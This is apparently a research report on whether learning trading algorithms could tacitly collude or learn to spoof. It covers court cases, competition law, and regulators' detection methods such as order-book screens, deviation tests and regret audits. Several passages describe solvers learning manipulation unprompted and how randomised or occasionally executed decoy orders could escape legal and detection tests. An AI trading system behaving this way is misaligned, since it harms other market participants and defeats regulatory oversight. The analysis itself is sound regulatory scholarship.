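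Other trading firms use machine learning with no visible connection to poker solvers. Jane Street's job advertisement *Machine Learning Researcher* lists reinforcement learning agents alongside language models, image models and recommendation systems as approaches applicants should understand.

No public source documents CFR choosing trades in a live market. Trading firms have reason to keep a successful method secret, so this lack of documentation is only weak evidence that nobody uses CFR this way. Outsiders also cannot tell from public order data, which do not usually identify the firm behind an order, let alone the team or program that sent it. Even someone who could identify EquiLibre's orders would not know whether its training rewarded long-run profit, let simulated rivals retaliate, or used episodes long enough for the threat of retaliation to matter.

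### How Nasdaq dealers kept spreads wide

The strongest evidence of collusive quoting in a financial market involves human dealers. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted most shares in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) examined quotes from 1991 for 100 actively traded Nasdaq shares. For 70 of them, including Apple, dealers almost never used odd eighths such as $40⅛ or $40⅜. They quoted in quarters, so the spread was at least 25 cents. Someone who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250, compared with $125 at the smallest possible spread.

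Prices often cluster at round numbers for reasons other than collusion. Traders may use fewer prices to simplify negotiation, and a dealer with high costs may need a wide spread. Christie and Schultz found that neither trading activity nor the usual influences on spreads could explain the pattern, and that comparable shares on the New York and American exchanges traded at odd and even eighths alike. They raised the possibility that the dealers were colluding implicitly.

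More persuasive evidence came after newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In a follow-up study, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found that dealers in Microsoft, Amgen and Cisco sharply increased their use of odd eighths on 27 May, and that average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half. Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day. Virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed together. A fall in dealers' costs is unlikely to explain such a large overnight drop in spreads after news coverage.

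Grossman, Miller and colleagues (1997) remained unconvinced. They argued in *Clustering and Competition in Asset Markets* that prices also cluster in many markets where nobody suspects collusion. Their argument weakens the original comparison but does not explain why so many dealers abandoned the habit at once.

The US Justice Department sued 24 securities firms in July 1996 and settled with them the same day. It alleged that dealers shared an understanding about which quotes to use and pressured those who broke it, including by telephone. The firms admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. They agreed not to coordinate quotes and to let compliance staff listen to a sample of traders' calls. Dealers separately paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims.

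Dealers may have learned the convention by watching one another, but at least some apparently enforced it by telephone, so this is a doubtful example of purely tacit collusion. Trading programs would have to enforce a convention without such calls.

Order routing also helped the dealers. Brokers often sent orders to a favoured dealer that promised to match the best price, whoever had quoted it. *Competition and Collusion in Dealer Markets* (Dutta and Madhavan, 1997) showed how this makes collusion easier. A dealer that halved its spread from 25 to 12.5 cents had to more than double its orders to earn more. If most orders were already promised to other dealers, it could not attract enough to gain from the cut, even if nobody retaliated, much as in Han's stag hunt.

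The Nasdaq case suggests that having many competitors may not be enough to prevent collusion. Some of these shares had dozens of dealers, far more than the number at which collusion usually weakens in simulations. But the quotes carried the dealers' names, and the rule was so simple that anyone could spot a violation. On a modern exchange, a solver could usually detect that another trader had undercut it, but not identify which one.

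### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best-known field study of pricing algorithms is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, which first appeared in 2020. German petrol stations have had to report their price changes to the competition authority since 2013, so the researchers had a detailed record of prices across the country. Pricing software became widely available in 2017.

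The researchers did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time. Many of the shifts occurred in mid-2017, which fits the arrival of the software.

Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because a station might buy software when it already expects higher margins. The researchers therefore used adoption by other stations of the same brand as an instrumental variable to predict whether a station would adopt. If a brand's head office introduces software across the country, a station in one town gets it for reasons that have little to do with local competition. This method works only if the brand's decision affects local margins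 through the software alone. That condition would fail if a brand also decided to compete less aggressively when it introduced the software.

In the 2020 version of the study, adoption raised average margins by about 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. The results for markets with one or two stations were:

| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
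| Two stations, one adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% increase |

If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, a station without competitors (first row) should have benefited too. The other two rows suggest that margins rose because of how the two programs interacted. Margins are a small part of the price of petrol, so a 28% increase in them adds only a few cents per litre.

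Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers interpret this delay as a sign that the algorithms learned tacitly collusive strategies. The delay also makes some simpler explanations less likely, since a program designed from the start to match every price cut should have had an effect almost immediately.

However, the programs cannot have learned the way Calvano and colleagues' sellers did, which took 850,000 rounds on average. A station that changed its price 20 times a day would make 7,300 changes in a year, less than 1% of that. The software must have used a faster method, shared data across many stations or started with some knowledge of the market. The vendor may also have updated it, or station managers may have needed a year to trust its recommendations and stop overriding them.

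The data do not show how the software worked or whether two neighbouring stations had bought the same product. The researchers also could not run a deviation test by forcing one station to cut its price. The pattern fits tacit collusion better than the obvious alternatives, but it does not establish that the stations' programs had learned to punish price cuts.

### Is there a comparable study of trading?

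No published study has measured how learning algorithms affect competition in trading the way Assad and colleagues did for petrol-pricing software. Research on automated trading in general mostly points towards stronger competition.

Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied a 2003 change on the New York Stock Exchange that made automated trading easier. The exchange introduced the change for different shares at different times, so the researchers could compare shares that had it with shares that did not yet have it. More automated trading narrowed the spreads on large companies' shares. But the part of the spread that liquidity providers kept as revenue rose for a while, because their losses to informed traders fell faster than spreads did. The researchers suggest that the new algorithms had temporary market power. A shortage of competitors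 could produce such power without collusion.

*High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019) follows 11 high-frequency traders as they joined Alpha, a new Canadian exchange, over four years. As more of them arrived, spreads on Alpha converged to those on the larger Toronto Stock Exchange, and other investors' trading costs fell. If the early entrants had been colluding, the later ones evidently did not preserve the arrangement. The decline was gradual, however, whereas simple models of price competition predict that two rivals are enough to eliminate excess profits. The results fit a model in which traders compete over how much they offer to trade, and each additional competitor lowers costs a little further. In such a model, spreads can remain above cost even when every trader optimises alone, so a wide spread is not enough to show collusion.

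Both studies cover algorithms in general, most of them probably simpler than a self-play system. The setting also differs from the two cases in which researchers found signs of collusion:

| | Nasdaq dealers, early 1990s | German petrol duopolies | Order books for large US shares today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors | Often dozens | Two | Many |
| Can a rival identify who undercut? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
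| Smallest practical price step | 12.5 cents a share | About 1 cent a litre | Usually 1 cent a share |
| Does undercutting attract customers? | Often very few | Yes | Yes |

The last column describes public exchanges. Many US brokers send small investors' orders to a few large trading firms, which fill them at the best public price or slightly better. This resembles the old Nasdaq arrangement, because a firm that posts a better quote on an exchange does not automatically receive those orders. A few firms also dominate London's speed races, where Aquilina and colleagues found that the top six accounted for more than 80% of wins and losses. Collusion between learning programs seems more plausible in concentrated parts of the market like these than among all the traders in a heavily traded share. Schmid told Bloomberg that noise makes financial data difficult to learn from. That noise would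 also make it harder for a program to notice that a rival had stopped cooperating.

A study of trading modelled on the petrol-station research would need to know when each firm started using a learning algorithm, and in which shares. Researchers could then compare shares where one major market maker had adopted an algorithm with shares where two had, while accounting for changes in news, volatility and informed trading. Regulators may hold records that identify the firms, but they do not show which program chose an order. Inferring adoption from a change in behaviour would also be harder than at a petrol station, because trading firms already reacted within a fraction of a second before adopting the algorithms, and they update their software constantly.

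Studying EquiLibre's entry alone might reveal little. In Germany, margins in two-station markets stayed the same when only one station adopted the software. If trading works similarly, spreads could stay the same or even narrow when one firm uses a poker-derived system, and researchers would still not know what would happen once its main rivals used one too.

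## Court and enforcement records: spoofing, intent and agreement

Investigators can get evidence of who placed each order, which program sent it, and what the trader asked the programmer to build. Researchers usually lack this evidence. In the spoofing cases below, people placed false orders by hand or had someone write a program to do it. No program learned its strategy by itself, so the cases are useful mainly for what they show about proof.

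### Intent in the United States, effect in Europe

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned a few disruptive practices in US derivatives markets. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) quotes the bans and explains how the regulator interprets them. One ban covers spoofing, and another covers "intentional or reckless disregard for the orderly execution of transactions" during the closing period. The definition of spoofing mentions only an "intent to cancel", so a reckless trader can break the closing-period rule but not the spoofing rule. The CFTC accepts this reading, and adds that cancelling an order after a good-faith attempt to trade is legal.

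The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, defines manipulation first by an order's effect on the market. Manipulation includes placing an order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. The regulation explicitly covers algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. A trader has a defence if the order had legitimate reasons and followed an accepted market practice. An annex lists warning signs that regulators must consider, though these are not necessarily manipulation in themselves. Britain kept almost identical wording after leaving the EU.

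In Europe, a regulator can impose a civil fine for market abuse without proving intent. In a 2010 case about the broker Winterflood Securities, England's Court of Appeal held that a firm could commit market abuse under an earlier version of the UK rules without meaning to distort the market. Intent still matters, because criminal charges generally require it and a trader's reasons are part of the defence.

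In the earlier order-book example, a trader displayed offers to sell 5,000 shares in order to buy 200 cheaply. A US derivatives prosecutor would have to show that the trader meant to cancel those offers when displaying them. A European regulator could ask whether the offers gave a misleading picture of supply, and the answer would be the same if a solver had chosen the orders.

### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

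In November 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia in the first criminal trial under the US ban on spoofing. In *USA v. Michael Coscia*, Judge Ripple (2017) describes one round of the scheme in copper futures. Coscia offered to sell five contracts just above the market price, then placed much larger buy orders at rising prices until someone bought the five. He then reversed the process, displaying 184 contracts for sale so that he could buy five back one price step lower, a difference worth $62.50 on five contracts. Each round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and made $1.4 million.

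The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy". The program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually in milliseconds, or when another trader accepted part of one, or when the small order had traded in full. The trading records matched this design:

| Share of orders that traded | Small orders | Large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
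| Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% |

Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders.

Coscia argued that his orders were genuine because anyone could have traded with them, and that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Judge Ripple replied that a legal cancellation responds to something that happens after the trader places the order, but Coscia had planned to cancel from the start. The government did not have to show that the spoofing had moved the market. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the three-year prison sentence.

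The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) notes that the trial testimony largely matched the conduct in Coscia's earlier settlements with the CFTC and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The same program had therefore broken the rules in both the US and Britain, but only the US criminal case required a jury to decide what Coscia had intended.

### Sarao, a programmer and an acquittal

Navinder Sarao, who traded US stock-index futures from a house in west London, also left written evidence. He complained to a programmer that other traders kept accepting his spoof orders, and asked for software to prevent this. One of his programs kept large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and moved them whenever the price moved. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing and agreed to forfeit $12.9 million. In 2020, after he helped the government, a judge sentenced him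 to time served and a year of home confinement.

Prosecutors had less success against Jitesh Thakkar, whose company wrote software for Sarao. At the 2019 trial, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy and the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, which prosecutors then dropped. Thakkar's company had built a specific function at a customer's request. It would presumably be harder still to convict a designer who had only programmed a solver to make money.

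In April 2018, a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former precious-metals trader at the bank UBS, of conspiracy to commit commodities fraud, the only charge left after a dispute over where the trial could take place. *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* (2019) describes the case as that year's only criminal spoofing trial and the second ever. Prosecutors relied on trading patterns and the testimony of former colleagues. Flotron had placed his orders by hand, so they had no software rule for cancelling orders to show the jury. Juries do not explain their verdicts, so it is impossible to know how much the lack of such a rule mattered.

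### When the firm pays

In November 2019, Tower Research Capital, now EquiLibre's trading partner, settled its case over the conduct of three former traders. According to the CFTC (2019), they placed thousands of spoof orders in stock-index futures from at least March 2012 to December 2013. They hid part of each genuine order and displayed the spoof orders in full. To disguise the pattern, they often used a tool that split a spoof order into smaller orders of random sizes.

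Tower agreed to pay $67.4 million, made up of about $32.6 million to compensate for market losses, $10.5 million in profits and a $24.4 million penalty. According to the Department of Justice's *Tower Research Capital LLC Agrees to Pay $67 Million*, all three traders belonged to one team, and Tower dismissed them in early 2014 and later invested in surveillance and changed its senior management. Two of the traders had pleaded guilty. The conduct ended about ten years before Tower's agreement with EquiLibre and had nothing to do with that company or its methods.

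JPMorgan's settlement in September 2020 was much larger. The CFTC (2020) found that the bank's traders had placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders in precious-metals and US Treasury futures over at least eight years. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan pays $920 million to settle spoofing claims* (2020) reports that the bank admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay a $436.4 million fine and $311.7 million in restitution, and to give up more than $172 million in profits.

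Both firms were liable for what their traders did on their behalf. That liability normally depends on an employee having the necessary intent, and there may be no such employee if a solver learns to spoof by itself. However, JPMorgan was separately found to have failed to supervise its traders diligently, according to a commissioner's statement published by the CFTC. The bank had missed or mishandled warning signs, including its own surveillance alerts. A regulator can prove this kind of failure without showing that any supervisor wanted the spoofing to happen.

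### The newest cases

Recent US cases have involved individuals trading on a smaller scale. *This Medical Resident's "Fast Trading" Strategy Just Cost Him Over $500K* (Chmiel, 2025) reports a December 2025 settlement over alleged spoofing outside regular trading hours. The trader allegedly used friends' and relatives' accounts and made nearly $374,000.

In June 2026 Mingran Wang, an investment manager in California, pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The securities regulator, the SEC (2026), alleges that Wang manipulated more than 150 thinly traded foreign stocks between October 2021 and November 2024 and made more than $1.3 million. Wang allegedly placed spoof orders through one brokerage and real orders through another, so neither brokerage could see the whole strategy. On two days in January 2023, his trading reportedly made up all the volume in one of the stocks.

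The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes notes that investigators allegedly found on Wang's computer. One read that the "most important thing is to hide", and another advised randomising the pattern. These notes, like the Tower traders' use of random order sizes, help show intent because an honest trader has less reason to disguise an order. Such evidence would be less useful against a solver, which might randomise its order sizes as part of an equilibrium strategy even if nobody meant to hide anything.

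### The Jane Street dispute

In an interim order of 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street, a US trading firm, of manipulating Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. SEBI alleged unlawful gains of about ₹48.4 billion, then worth roughly $570 million. Its main objection is to real trades, so the case does not depend on false orders.

SEBI's order gives 17 January 2024 as an example. In the morning, Jane Street bought about ₹44 billion of bank shares and futures, which SEBI says pushed the index up. Meanwhile, it built an options position, equivalent to about ₹321 billion of shares, that would profit if the index fell. It later sold the shares and futures, which SEBI says pushed the index back down. Jane Street lost about ₹0.6 billion on the shares and futures and made about ₹7.3 billion on the options.

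Jane Street says it was doing ordinary index arbitrage, buying shares where they are cheap and selling the equivalent through options where they are expensive. Under either explanation, the firm would have bought shares and taken the opposite position in options. SEBI's strongest point is the difference in size between the two positions. An arbitrageur usually keeps them roughly equal, so that a move in the index hardly matters. Jane Street's options position was seven times larger, so it stood to gain a great deal from a fall. That alone does not prove manipulation, because a trader may legally bet on a fall while also doing some arbitrage.

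Jane Street told the Securities Appellate Tribunal in September 2026 that investigations by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). It denied the allegations again in October (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*). SEBI replied that the firm had enough material to answer the case and should explain its trading instead of asking for more documents (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*).

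On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on whether Jane Street should receive more records, including order logs that identify the firms it traded with. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that SEBI considers those firms' identities irrelevant because it does not allege collusion, and that SEBI says it is still investigating. SEBI lifted a temporary trading ban after Jane Street put the disputed sum in escrow. The tribunal has not decided whether the trades were manipulative.

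Other firms may have used a similar method in smaller shares. *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that in September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian companies that it says used futures trades to distort prices and profit on options.

A solver could learn this kind of trade if its simulator included both shares and options and let its purchases move the index. By SEBI's figures for 17 January, Jane Street made about ₹12 on options for every ₹1 it lost on shares and futures. A program that maximised total profit would accept that loss whether or not the result counted as manipulation. Training it not to place misleading orders would not prevent this, because the trade uses real orders.

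### When nobody wrote the cancelling rule

Suppose a firm trains a solver only to make money, and the solver learns to display 5,000 shares for sale, buy 200 and then cancel the sell order. The firm's programmers never asked for a decoy, so no one could give testimony like Park's. The program cannot be guilty of a crime because it is not a legal person, so prosecutors would need to find someone at the firm who intended the cancellations.

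Authorities might argue that a person who keeps running the program after learning what it does has adopted its strategy. This argument would be strong if the compliance department had reported the pattern and a manager had ordered the program to continue, but weak on the first day of trading. Even later, a manager could say that knowing the program usually cancelled its orders was different from wanting it to cancel a particular one.

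The solver's own strategy might not settle the matter either. Coscia's program always tried to avoid trading on its large orders, but a solver might leave a large order in place if the price moved favourably and cancel it otherwise. *Was that trader really spoofing?*, a 2016 article by the law firm Thompson Coburn, argues that the ban covers only an unqualified intention to cancel before execution. If courts accepted this, a solver willing to trade on its misleading orders 2% of the time might escape the ban, even though those orders would mislead other traders almost as much as Coscia's did.

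Prosecutors and regulators have other options that require less proof of intent:

| Rule | What the authority must show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | Intent to cancel when placing the order | A person must have had the intent |
| CFTC rule on manipulative devices | Deception, through intent or recklessness | Covers derivatives and commodities, not ordinary shares |
| Section 17(a)(3) of the US Securities Act | Negligence, in a civil case | Protects buyers, not sellers |
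| CFTC duty to supervise | Inadequate supervision | Covers only registered firms |
| EU and UK market-abuse rules | A misleading signal, or a likely one | Firm may show legitimate reasons |

Negligence may be the most practical test in cases involving US shares. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that negligence is enough to violate Section 17(a)(3), one of the provisions the SEC used against Wang. After Byrd's experiments, a firm that didn't check a program for spoofing before deploying it, and rewarded it only for profit, would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

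A regulator could also fine a firm for failing to supervise, though that would not make the firm guilty of spoofing. JPMorgan had a duty to supervise people, and a regulator could apply the same standard to a program that traded for a registered firm. But some firms that trade only their own money in futures do not have to register with the CFTC. The agency proposed registering more algorithmic traders in 2015 and dropped the plan in 2020. EU rules go further by requiring investment firms to have controls that prevent their trading systems from breaking the Market Abuse Regulation.

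Yavar Bathaee proposed a more general solution in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). Courts would keep the usual intent test for programs that people understand and supervise, and relax it when a program is opaque or acts on its own. This would stop a firm from gaining legal protection by knowing less about its program. But a poker-style solver may be hard to classify this way, because an investigator can look up exactly how likely a frozen solver is to take each action, yet not know why it takes that action.

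Lawmakers could also make firms strictly liable for any manipulation by their programs, however careful the firms had been. Yesha Yadav argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016) that intent, negligence and strict liability are all poorly suited to algorithmic trading, partly because even careful designers cannot fully predict how their programs will behave alongside others. Strict liability might also lead market makers to post fewer quotes, since they constantly cancel orders and could not be sure which cancellations a regulator would later object to.

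A court could take a narrower approach by applying Cartea and colleagues' definition of spoofing and asking whether the firm would have been better off if the misleading order did not trade. This test would not require anyone to have written a cancelling rule. But the court would need a reliable estimate of what would have happened if the order had traded, and the two sides would probably produce different simulations.

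### Why tacit collusion mostly escapes

Proving agreement is a similar problem in competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers a "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. The Supreme Court wrote in 1993 that tacit collusion is "not in itself unlawful". Judges therefore look for signs of an agreement, such as messages between rivals or behaviour that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

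EU law also covers "concerted practices", a wider term than "agreement". In 1972 the European Court of Justice described them as coordination that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". But the court later confirmed that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. If two firms' separately trained solvers avoided undercutting each other, the firms could claim to be adapting in this way, even if each solver had learned to punish the other.

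Past cases about financial markets, including the Nasdaq one, have therefore relied heavily on evidence of communication. In 2019, the European Commission fined five banks €1.07 billion because their currency traders shared information in online chatrooms. Even messages do not guarantee a conviction. In 2018, a New York jury acquitted three former currency traders of a similar US charge.

Using software to carry out a price-fixing agreement does not protect the people who made it. In 2015 David Topkins pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing the prices of posters sold online. He had agreed with other sellers to use pricing programs that would coordinate their prices, and that agreement was the offence.

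Harrington proposes banning certain pricing algorithms themselves. Courts rely on evidence of communication between people partly because they cannot observe a manager's strategy directly. They can examine a program's strategy, and could forbid rules that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. Deciding which rules to forbid is difficult because a promise to match competitors' prices also makes undercutting less attractive, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that even tables of random numbers often returned to their old prices after a forced cut.

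European market-abuse law might cover some tacit collusion that competition law does not. It prohibits behaviour that secures a price at an "abnormal or artificial level", even if there was no agreement. A regulator could argue that two solvers keeping a spread wide were doing this. But the regulator would have to establish what the normal spread was, and market makers have no general duty to offer the narrowest spread they can afford.

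### One vendor, several clients

A shared supplier could provide the missing agreement. In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors coordinate through a common partner rather than directly. In 2016, the European Court of Justice considered a version of this in a case about Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same booking system, Eturas. Its administrator sent them a message announcing a limit on discounts and then changed the software to apply it. The court held that national judges could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in the coordination, unless they had distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting.

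US courts have been reluctant to infer an agreement from shared software alone. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that licensed the same pricing program. The hotels could ignore its recommendations, and the claim did not depend on the program pooling their confidential information. Being free to ignore recommendations would help trading firms less, because nobody can review a solver's quotes when it changes them many times a second.

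Using competitors' private data could make a case stronger. The US Justice Department sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, in 2024 for using confidential information from competing landlords. A settlement proposed in November 2025 would bar the company from training its models on private data less than a year old. A trading vendor would face a similar risk if it used one client's unpublished orders to decide how another client's solver should trade.

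How a vendor is paid could matter too. EquiLibre may receive a share of its partner's profits, but this gives it no reason to favour collusion while it works with only one market maker. Suppose instead that a vendor received 20% of both traders' profits in the earlier market-making game. It would earn 0.4 per round if both quoted wide spreads and 0.08 if both quoted narrow ones. If the vendor trained the two solvers to maximise its own income, it would be training them as a team, and clients who knew this would struggle to claim that they had acted independently.

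If one firm runs all the copies, coordination between them cannot be an illegal agreement under Section 1, because US law treats a company and its wholly owned subsidiaries as a single party. The firm could still break the rules against wash trades if the copies traded with each other, since wash trades create the appearance of activity without a real change of ownership.

A 2025 California law covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data. It applies beyond housing, unlike New York's law of the same year, and the data can be public. A solver that reads rivals' quotes from an exchange and trades for two firms might therefore fit the definition. But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or when someone coerces another person into adopting its prices. Federal securities rules may also take priority, since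 the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that they can block conflicting competition claims.

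## Whether regulators could detect learned collusion or manipulation

If a solver learned to spoof or collude by itself, no programmer could testify about its purpose, as one did at Michael Coscia's trial. A regulator would have to rely on the trading records and whatever it could learn from the program.

### What supervisors can see

US brokers and exchanges report every order, change, cancellation and trade in shares and options to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The database does not cover futures, so a regulator investigating a strategy that spans shares and futures has to combine separate records. In the EU, firms report each completed transaction, and regulators can also demand the order records. The transaction reports include a code for the program that made the trading decision. A supervisor can use the code to group one program's trades, but it is only a label the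 firm chose.

Firms and exchanges in the EU and Britain must also report any order or trade that they reasonably suspect is abusive. This works best for conduct that compliance staff already recognise, such as a cluster of large cancelled orders. They seem very unlikely to report that the firm's solver had stopped undercutting a rival, since that usually breaks no rule.

EU rules also require investment firms to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. Firms mainly test for malfunctions, checking that the algorithm works with the exchange's systems and will not cause disorderly trading. An algorithm that kept spreads wide could therefore pass.

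| Evidence | Who normally has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Orders, cancellations and trades | Regulators, exchanges and the firm | What the program did |
| Training reward and simulator | The firm | Whether false orders or retaliation paid off in training |
| Network weights | The firm | How a frozen program would respond to a given situation |
| Rivals' responses to moves that nobody made | Nobody | Whether undercutting would have led to retaliation |

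A regulator can try to obtain the solver's weights, but they are nearly impossible to interpret. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out that even the source code of a program based on a deep neural network reveals little about its behaviour. They add that expert reviews of code are expensive and could leak trade secrets. The reward and the simulator are easier to interpret and would show, for example, whether the training episodes were long enough for the solver to learn retaliation.

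### Spoofing patterns in the order book

Regulators can screen for spoofing by comparing how often a trader's large and small orders trade, and how long each kind stays open. Coscia's pattern stood out because his small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) traded about 445 times as often as his large ones. A high cancellation rate does not identify a spoofer, because honest market makers also cancel most of their orders.

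Regulators can also track the balance between buy and sell orders in the order book. In the earlier example, offers to sell rose from 53% of the displayed shares to 87% when the spoofer added 5,000 shares, then fell back to 53% after the cancellation. Regulators can screen for traders who repeatedly buy during such a swing and sell during the opposite one. A single occurrence is weak evidence, since a market maker may buy 200 shares and then cancel its sell orders because the price has moved.

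These patterns come from known cases, most of which involved people or simple scripts. Byrd's experiment suggests that they may carry over to learned spoofing, because a detector trained on a scripted spoofer also gave a high score to a program that had learned to spoof by itself. But manipulators that adapt can become harder to detect. Regulators can partly compensate by measuring effects, such as whether prices regularly move after a trader's large orders appear and whether that trader profits from the move. This evidence is more useful under Europe's effect-based rules.

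### Price and spread screens for collusion

Christie and Schultz's count of odd-eighth quotes was a very effective collusion screen. Modern quotes rarely show such an obvious gap, so a screen now has to compare spreads with market makers' costs.

One common measure is the realised spread, which is twice the difference between the trade price and the midpoint of the best quotes a few minutes later. Suppose a market maker sells a share at $100.02 when the midpoint is $100.01. If the midpoint is $100.013 five minutes later, the market maker has kept 0.7 cents of the one cent it hoped to earn, so the realised spread is twice that, or 1.4 cents. If the realised spread in one share stays at three cents while similar shares have realised spreads of one cent, a regulator has a reason to investigate.

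The gap would not prove collusion, because market makers may need more compensation for holding a volatile share, or the share may have only two market makers. Sudden changes are more informative, as in the Nasdaq case. A regulator could also look for short price wars, in which spreads narrow without news and then widen again. But if a threat of retaliation works perfectly, nobody undercuts and no price war appears in the records.

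Collusion among informed traders, like those in Dou and colleagues' simulations, would be even harder to detect, because an outsider without their information could hardly tell that their orders were too small.

### Deviation tests on a firm's own model

A regulator could run copies of competing firms' programs in a simulator, force one to undercut the others and watch how they respond. Only a regulator or another trusted party could ask competing firms for their programs. The test also needs a realistic simulation of everyone else in the market.

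Testing only one-round deviations would not be enough, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit of Q-learning sellers showed. They could calculate the best deviation plan exactly, because each seller faced only 225 situations, but an order book has far too many for an exact calculation. The tester would have to train a new program to search for a profitable deviation, as Koulouris and Campajola did. If the search finds one, the threat of retaliation is not enough to explain why the firm's program holds back. If it doesn't, the threat may be effective, or the search may have been poor.

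Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of simulated tests in general. A pricing program takes in so much information that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the real market may produce ones the tester never tried. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that a product can behave well in a test and differently in use. If a firm retrains its solver every night, a test result from the day before may no longer apply.

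Frozen solvers suit this kind of test better than human traders do, since a tester can put the same program in the same situation thousands of times. The CME already expects something similar. In the speech *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability*, US Federal Reserve governor Cook (2025) says the exchange recently reminded members that they must be able to explain and reproduce anything their algorithms do there. A firm can reproduce a randomised decision if it has saved the program and the random numbers, but explaining why the solver chose those probabilities is much harder.

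### Regret-based audits

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that needs neither source code nor a simulator. It tests whether the data a pricing program records during use are consistent with competitive behaviour, which they define as swap regret that shrinks towards zero. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and may use private information. For example, two hotels that both raise their prices on busy weekdays are responding to demand and would not fail the audit for doing so.

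In each round *t*, the program records the probability πᵗ(p) with which it would charge each price *p*, the price it actually charged and the quantity xᵗ it sold. For a seller with cost *c* per unit, the auditor estimates what each price would have earned:

ûᵗ(p) = (p − c) xᵗ / πᵗ(p) if the seller charged *p* in that round, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by the probability of a price corrects for how rarely the seller tried it. Suppose one trader in the earlier market-making game quotes wide 90% of the time and narrow 10% of the time, against a rival that always quotes wide. Over 1,000 rounds, the trader earns about 180 from 100 narrow quotes. Dividing by 0.1 gives 1,800, which is what it would have earned by quoting narrow in every round.

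The swap regret after *n* rounds is then

R(c) = (1/n) Σₚ maxₚ′ Σₜ πᵗ(p) [ûᵗ(p′) − ûᵗ(p)].

For each price *p*, the formula uses the replacement *p′* that would have raised profit the most. In the example, replacing wide quotes with narrow ones would have gained 0.8 in 90% of rounds. The regret is therefore 0.72 per round, and the trader would fail any reasonably strict audit.

That example leaves out the biggest difficulty, which is that regulators usually do not know a seller's costs. The auditor therefore calculates R(c) for every possible cost and uses the lowest value. In Rawat's pricing game, suppose both sellers charge 5, although the competitive price is 4 and each unit costs 1. The profits for one seller under different assumed costs are:

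| Assumed cost | Charging 4 | Charging 5 | Charging 6 | Regret from charging 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true cost) | 21 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

An auditor who knew the seller's true cost would find the regret of 1. Without that information, the auditor would pass the seller, because 5 looks like a competitive price for any cost from 1.5 to 3.5.

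Hartline and colleagues give an example in which the sellers' costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding sellers would charge about 0.60 and 0.66. But under the paper's demand formula, competing sellers with costs of about 0.26 and 0.38 would also charge the collusive prices. Experiments in a follow-up study, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), confirm that an auditor who knows very little about a seller's cost may miss prices above the competitive level.

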